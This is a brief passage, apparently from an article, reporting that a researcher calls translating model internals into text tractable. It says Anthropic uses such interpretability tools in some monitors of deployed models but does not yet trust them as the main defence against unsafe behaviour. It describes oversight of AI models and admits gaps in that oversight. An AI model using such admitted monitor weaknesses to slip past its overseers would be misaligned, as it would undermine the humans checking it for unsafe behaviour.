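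Lindsey describes translation into text as tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors for deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence against unsafe behaviour.
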